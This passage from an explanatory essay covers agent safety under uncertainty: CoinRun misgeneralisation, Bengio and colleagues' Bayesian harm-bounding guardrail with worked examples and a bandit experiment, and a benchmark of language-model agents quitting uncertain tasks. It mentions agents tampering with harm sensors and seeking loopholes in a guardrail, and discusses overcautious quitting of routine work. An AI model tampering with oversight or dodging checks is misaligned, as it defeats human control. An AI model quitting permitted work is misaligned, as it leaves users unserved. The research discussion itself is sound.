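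The opposite failure occurs in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trains on levels where a coin always lies at the right-hand end. The agent collects the coin about 95% of the time, but when the designers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut reports experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the agent could hand control to a mentor. An ensemble was no better than a random rule at choosing when to ask for help. Two simple rules did best: asking when the probability of the chosen action was low, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule asked mostly in levels that took a long time. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than detectors usually encounter. Another possible explanation is that every network in the ensemble had learned to go right, just as every hypothesis in the toy example relied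 on legs.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In that situation, averaging over hypotheses gives little weight to the one that matters. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes using the posterior to check an agent's actions rather than to choose them. For each action the agent proposes, the system estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

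They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee. Each member's view fits the available evidence, and one member is right. The others could outvote the member who correctly foresees harm. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate is never lower than the right member's.

Since some members are more plausible than others, the posterior has to limit who counts. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.9. The predictive average is

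$$0.90\times0.001+0.09\times0.2+0.01\times0.9\approx0.028.$$

A system that tolerates a 5% risk would allow the action. The risk is 20% under the worst theory with a posterior above 0.05, and a system that used this figure would block the action.

### Bounds with independent data

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a countable list of theories, all making different predictions about the data, with the true one on the list and given some prior probability. The system then picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises posterior times harm:

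$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid\mathcal{D})\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau).$$

In the example, the three products are 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009, so $\tilde\tau$ is the second theory and the estimated probability of harm is again 0.2. By the theorem, after some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds the one that $\tilde\tau$ gives.

The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior once there is enough independent data. Any other theory with a larger product has a smaller posterior, so its probability of harm must be larger than the true theory's. The theorem's weakness is that it doesn't specify how many observations are enough. If the third theory in the example is true but there is too little data to identify it, the real risk is 0.9 and the reported limit of 0.2 is wrong.

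### Bounds without independent data

An agent's actions influence what it sees next, so its observations are not independent and the true theory may never come to dominate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues instead use the weaker fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not rise on average. Because this reciprocal is always positive, it has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold. More generally, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

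The system ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total of posteriors up to and including its own. This total never exceeds 1, so if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

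With $\alpha=0.05$, the example keeps the first two theories, because 0.09 is more than 5% of 0.99 and 0.01 is less than 5% of 1. The limit is 0.2, as before. But if each theory started with a prior of one third, this $\alpha$ guarantees the limit with a probability of only about 85%. A 99% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.0033, which adds the third theory to the set and raises the limit to 0.9.

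The same reasoning applies when people rely on sensors to record harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors register it. Data can't distinguish the two theories while the sensors work, just as data from input 0 couldn't reveal the hidden coin in Young's example. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the system can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

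### The exploding bandit

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its experiments as toy settings in which the exact calculation is possible. An agent chooses among a machine's ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever has ten features that are present or absent, and its average reward is the number of present features that are on a hidden list. All 1,024 possible lists are equally probable at first. The agent seeks high rewards, which conflicts with safety because any single reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode.

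Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each rule. With a small $\alpha$, the cautious rule rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the predictive average, sometimes doing better on both explosions and reward and sometimes worse on both. The predictive average prevented all explosions when the tolerated risk was low enough.

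The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice. With 1,024 equally probable lists, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the agent can do almost nothing. At larger values of $\alpha$, the limit held more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because the rule overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the rule usually underestimated the risk when $\alpha$ was large.

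### Objections to the oracle

The theorems require the true theory to be on the list, but no list anyone could write is likely to contain a complete and correct theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that, with independent data, the posterior instead concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Even the closest theory can badly understate the probability of rare disasters, however, as the Gaussian did in the example by Owhadi and colleagues. A second, more promising reply is that the bounds might need only partial theories, just as people can imagine how a plan could go wrong without predicting everything else. For instance, whether a data centre's backup power would fail in a flood doesn't depend on next year's share prices. Bengio and colleagues leave deriving such bounds as an open problem.

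The next obstacle is computing the posterior. The proposed solution is amortised inference, which trains a neural network to output posterior probabilities quickly. There is evidence that this works for some structured problems, but finding every theory in the cautious set is much harder than estimating the posterior, because a single missing theory can invalidate the limit. The network would also make errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure that the agent doesn't find loopholes in it, but don't claim to have an answer. The attacks on Bayesian image classifiers suggest that an agent searching for approved actions could find them.

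Another objection is that if the theories are neural networks with the usual prior, most of the plausible ones may rely on the same spurious correlation as a single trained network. The posterior would then behave like a very large ensemble, and in CoinRun most of its networks would run to the right. The cautious rule partly answers this objection, because it needs only one theory in the set to predict harm. But the set has to include the theory that reward comes from the coin, and that theory may be hard to find. If its posterior probability is 0.0001, a thousand samples will miss it about 90% of the time. A better prior, perhaps over theories that people can read, would help, but then most of the benefit would come from the prior rather than from Bayesian uncertainty.

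The remaining problem is excessive caution, because some theory that fits all the data may always classify a harmless action as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Plaut describes theorems for a setting where one wrong choice can make all future reward impossible. They show that an agent that follows a standard learning method, but asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states, can approach the mentor's performance while the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar states and that the agent can measure similarity exactly, an ability that detectors of unfamiliar inputs lack.

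### Agents that may quit

Designers can also ask an agent to stop when it is unsure, which doesn't require calculating a posterior. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving bank accounts, medical records, door locks and other tools. The instructions were harmless but incomplete. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but the agent lacks the information to be sure who she is.

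Each model attempted every task under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting. The second said the agent could quit at any time. The third told it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The table compares the first prompt with the third for six of the models.

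| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The permissive second prompt raised safety by only 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to the models' strong tendency to complete tasks. This tendency would be expected if training rewards attempts but not abstaining.

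Helpfulness fell by more than the overall average in the models that responded most. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness score. The overall average is closer to zero because several open models, which hardly ever quit, gained slightly in helpfulness.

Claude 4 Sonnet could quit nearly three quarters of the tasks without becoming less helpful because its original helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. However, the benchmark's designers made its tasks risky and ambiguous. On routine work, where quitting is usually a mistake, the same prompt could reduce helpfulness much more, since an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence.

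Plaut, who took part in the study, points out that the experiment had no prompt that stressed safety without mentioning the option to quit, so the improvement may have come from the general safety warning. The experiment also didn't measure whether the agents quit the tasks on which their own probabilities were least certain.
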